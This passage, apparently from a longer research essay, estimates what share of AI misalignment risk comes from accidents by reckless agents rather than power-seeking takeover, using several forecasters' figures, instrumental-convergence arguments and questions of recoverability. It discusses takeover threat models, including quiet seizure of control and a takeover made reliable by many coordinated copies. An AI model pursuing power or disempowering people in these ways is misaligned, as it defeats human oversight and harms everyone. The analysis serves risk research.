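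The other shares in the table each come from a single source and are for existential catastrophe unless the row states otherwise.

| Source | Calculation | Accident share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Treat everything outside the six premises as accidents | At most 14–25% | Upper bound for one forecaster |
| Christiano, most people die | Treat all non-takeover deaths as accidents | 45% | Rough upper limit |
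| Christiano, any irreversible damage | Treat all non-takeover damage as accidents | 52% | Rough upper limit |
| Clarke and colleagues | Treat all of "other" as accidents | 34% | Illustration |
| Carlsmith | Choose a share and work out how common accidents must be | 10%, by assumption | Illustration |
| The 2026 Delphi study | Misalignment has only one combined figure | None | Unusable |

### Subtracting takeover from the total

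Lifland gave 30% for existential catastrophe through Carlsmith's six premises and roughly 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. The gap is 5–10 percentage points. If accidents filled all of it, the share would be:

5 ÷ (5 + 30) ≈ 14%, or 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

These are upper bounds because everything else in the gap lowers the share. Misuse and war reduce the part left for accidents, and power-seeking that the premises miss does the same while also adding to takeover. Suppose the gap is eight points, with four for misuse and war, two for missed power-seeking and two for accidents. Accidents would then make up 2 ÷ (2 + 32), or about 6%. Lifland never split the gap, so his accident share could be anywhere from zero to the bound.

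The bound doesn't apply to other forecasters. Lifland's estimate of takeover was the third highest among the reviewers, and a high takeover estimate keeps the share low. Someone who gave 3% to takeover and 8% to all AI risk would have the same five-point gap but an upper bound of 63%.

Carlsmith adds a "percentage point or two" to his 5%, but those extra points are for power-seeking, so the 17–29% that the same method would give can't be used as the share for accidents.

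Christiano's figures give much looser limits. He put the chance that most people die at 11% through takeover and 9% for other reasons. If accidents caused all the non-takeover deaths, their share would be 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. For any irreversible damage to the future, the same method gives 24 ÷ 46, or 52%. But the non-takeover causes he names are things like war, terrorism and unwise commitments, so the share is probably far lower. If accidents caused a tenth of the non-takeover deaths, the 45% would fall to about 8%.

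Even these limits aren't strict. Christiano counts any world governed by AI systems with the wrong values as a takeover, including one where people handed over power. If two of his 11 points were for these handovers, only nine would be for takeover through power-seeking, and the 45% limit would rise to 50%.

In the scenario survey that Clarke and colleagues published in 2021, the mean answer for "other" was 25%, and the three scenarios with misaligned systems had a combined mean of 49%. If all of "other" is counted as accidents and all three scenarios as takeover, accidents make up 34% of misalignment risk (25 ÷ (25 + 49)).

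This share is only an illustration, because it could be too high or too low. At least a few respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the three, so some of the 25% belongs under takeover. But people who expected accidents could have counted them under war or easy-to-measure goals. The easy-to-measure scenario had a mean of 18%, and moving all of it from takeover to accidents would raise the share to nearly 60%.

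### Looking for accidents in Carlsmith's other 95%

A different method starts from the possible futures in which Carlsmith's argument fails. In some of them his first three premises hold, but power-seeking never does a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth fails. The probability of such a future is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.208 × 0.35 ≈ 7.3%

Carlsmith's takeover figure is 5.1%. Accidents would need a probability of about 0.57% (5.1% ÷ 9) to make up 10% of the combined risk from accidents and takeover. If accidents happened only in these futures, which have a probability of 7.3%, about 8% of the futures would have to end in an accidental existential catastrophe (0.57 ÷ 7.3). That is a high rate for disasters that people have strong reasons to prevent.

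But accidents could also happen if the argument fails at a different premise. The grid agent, for instance, fits a future where premise 3 is false. The next table repeats the calculation for each of the first five premises, each time assuming that every existential accident happens in that row.

| First premise that fails | Probability | Fraction that must end in an existential accident for a 10% share |
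|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35% | 1.6% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 13% | 4.4% |
| 3. Avoiding power-seeking is much harder | 31% | 1.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| 5. Power-seeking disempowers humanity | 8.1% | 7.0% |

If accidents could happen in any of these futures, only about 0.6% of them would have to end in an accident for accidents to make up 10% of the risk, and about 5.4% for accidents to make up half. Looking only at the futures where premise 4 fails therefore makes a 10% share seem much harder to reach than it is.

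Carlsmith gives no accident rate for any row, so none of this shows the share. The rows also differ in ways that affect accidents. If premise 1 fails, agents are weaker and may have less access to dangerous equipment. If premise 4 fails because companies are careful, the same care should prevent many accidents. His later estimate of more than 10% would raise the required probability of accidents to at least 1.1%, roughly double.

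### How the severity threshold changes the share

An identity that holds for accidents and takeovers alike explains why the share depends so much on the severity threshold:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential | catastrophe) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

A catastrophe here means an acute disaster above a stated threshold, such as a million deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the same two routes but gives no probabilities. In one, harm spreads, and attempts to stop it and to preserve or rebuild civilisation all fail. In the other, people delegate more and more authority until they have no realistic way of getting it back, which can happen without a disaster.

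The last term is practically zero for accidents, because a reckless agent has to do enormous damage before it can ruin humanity's prospects, but it could be large for takeover, since AI systems might gain control quietly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an accidental catastrophe is 10% likely and has a 1% chance of becoming existential. The same forecaster thinks a catastrophe from attempted takeover is 5% likely and has an 80% chance of becoming existential, with the other 20% being attempts that fail. Leaving quiet takeovers aside:

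- share of catastrophes = 10 ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 67%
- share of existential catastrophes = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 4) ≈ 2%

These numbers are invented, but the relationship between them is general. Without quiet takeovers, the odds of accident against takeover change as follows:

existential odds = catastrophe odds × (accidents' chance of becoming existential ÷ takeovers' chance)

In the example, accidents outnumber takeovers two to one among all catastrophes, but among existential catastrophes there is one accident for every 40 takeovers. The next table keeps the two-to-one odds and the 80% chance that a takeover becomes existential, and varies only the chance that an accident does.

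| Chance that an accidental catastrophe becomes existential | Accident share of existential risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% |

Nobody has good evidence for choosing between the first three rows, which differ by a factor of about 80. Quiet takeovers would lower every figure in the table. If they added two percentage points to existential risk, the 2.4% would fall to 1.6%.

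*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* shows a milder version of the same effect. Causes other than loss of control account for 65% of its AI catastrophes but only 51% of its existential ones, because it estimates that 36% of those catastrophes are unrecoverable, compared with 63% for loss of control. The drop is small because these two rates are much closer together than the rates for the invented accidents and takeovers.

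At the other end of the severity scale, where hardly anyone gets hurt, most of the misalignment that Anthropic has reported in its own models is reckless. A share based on these incidents would be close to 100%, but it would be a mistake to apply it to catastrophes.

### Do capable misaligned agents seek power by default?

The case for a low share depends heavily on instrumental convergence. If nearly every capable agent with a flawed goal would seek power, few would be reckless without also seeking power, so a catastrophe would be more likely from the start to be a takeover than an accident.

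Christian Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, tries to make this idea precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He models an agent's choices as a decision tree that ends in a set of outcomes. He assigns values to the outcomes at random, without favouring any of them, to represent ignorance about the agent's goals. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with random values would be more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent under several definitions, to different degrees.

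Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, whether an agent would gain more power by controlling a second electricity company or a biology laboratory may depend on what it wants to do. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict which the agent would choose in such cases. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

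If that is right, the accident share should fall as AI improves, and an estimate that is accurate for the next few years could be far too high for 2070. An agent that can damage a power grid but has no realistic chance of ruling the world has less reason to gather power, so its misalignment is more likely to cause an accident. A much more capable agent with the same flawed goal might have a good reason to attempt a takeover.

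Two other philosophers doubt the usual argument that AI agents will seek power. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. Thorstad argues that existing mathematical theorems don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney points out that neither offers a comprehensive argument that agents won't seek power. Their objections weaken one reason to expect accidents to make up a small share of misalignment risk, without showing that the share is large.

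Hägele and colleagues found inconsistency in models' errors, which is another reason to expect more accidents relative to takeovers. On the hardest questions, larger models tended to be less consistent than smaller ones, although the trend was noisy. This inconsistency should hinder a takeover more than an accident. If a takeover needed 100 steps in a row and the agent had a 97% chance of staying on course at each, it would finish about 5% of the time, whereas a reckless agent might cause an accident in a single step.

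The accident share could therefore rise because takeovers became rarer, even if accidents became no more common. But many random errors would be plain malfunctions, which the share leaves out. A capable system might also correct its own errors. Hägele and colleagues found that combining many attempts made models more consistent, and a system with thousands of copies could do the same during a takeover.

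### Can people recover from an accident?

Accidents' share of the risk depends at least as much on whether humanity can recover as on whether the AI seeks power, because recoverability determines how many accidental catastrophes become existential. Carlsmith's argument about correction implies that very few do, except perhaps those whose harms outlast the agent, such as pandemics.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* is more pessimistic about these. It argues that losing 95% of the population would be enough to end civilisation, because the survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. It adds that the accidental release of a single highly optimised pathogen might do this. The essay is about an AGI under human control, but a reckless agent could release the same pathogen.

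The argument about fossil fuels seems hasty. If 95% of people died, about 400 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in the late Middle Ages, and they would have libraries, metal and some machines. Ord's reasons for doubting that a collapse would be permanent apply here too. A commenter on the essay adds that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would help against an engineered pandemic as they do against a natural one. These measures may not be enough against a pathogen designed by a system much more capable than any person, but someone who expects extinction has to explain why all of them would fail.

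Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar standard because people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster doesn't automatically kill everyone. They also point out that institutions relying on the same AI models could fail together, which would make recovery harder. If one reckless agent ran every country's grid, there might be no unaffected country to send engineers and spare parts.

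Accidents can also change the risk of takeover. A bad one might lower it by prompting stricter rules, or raise it by weakening the institutions that would otherwise stop a takeover. If an accident helped to cause a successful takeover, a forecaster would probably count the event only as a takeover.

### Why not divide one source's figure by another's?

An accident share calculated by combining sources depends so much on the choice of takeover estimate that its precision is misleading. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives about a 17% chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 2030. Subtracting Carlsmith's 5% for takeover leaves 12 points, or 71% of the total. Subtracting Soares's estimate of more than 77% instead would make the accident share negative, while subtracting Thorstad's 0.00002% would make it almost 100%.

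None of these answers is meaningful, because they combine estimates that aren't comparable. The 17% covers far milder disasters than the reviewers' figures do, the dates are forty years apart, and the forecasters are different people with very different views. One person's low estimate of takeover can't be used to work out how much of another person's misalignment estimate is for accidents.

The sources also use "accident" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures, such as coding errors and inadequate testing, and treats misalignment as a separate category. It compares these accidents to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of a missing hyphen. Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk counts takeover by a power-seeking AI system as an accident risk. Harm from a reckless agent usually fits neither description, so a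 figure for "accidents" from one source can't safely be combined with a figure from the other to calculate a share.

Figures from the same source can be incompatible as well. The Delphi study estimates risks from misalignment and unreliable systems separately, and dividing the estimate for unreliable systems by the sum of the two would give between 23% and 51%. But the misalignment estimate includes both accidents and takeovers, so this would compare plain malfunctions with a mixture of the two. The study also acknowledges that its "catastrophic" level may not be equally severe for every kind of harm, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Accidents would mostly reach that level through deaths or financial losses, whereas takeovers could reach it through lasting political control, so even separate figures for accidents and takeovers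 might not describe equally bad outcomes.

The contest essay multiplies two Metaculus forecasts, a 38% chance that at least a tenth of the population dies within a five-year period by 2100 and a 46% chance that such a disaster would come from AI, to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, based on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress, to get a 26% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. If the Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was 90% likely, the essay should have divided by 90% instead, which gives 19%. The division also assumes that no AI catastrophe happens without AGI by 2070, which leaves out accidents caused by weaker agents.

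Changing the 65% would not affect the essay's split between loss of control and other causes, because both figures would change by the same factor. For the same reason, a share calculated from a single source can be reasonable even if all the source's probabilities are too high. When the numerator and denominator come from different forecasters, there is no longer this reason to expect the errors to cancel.
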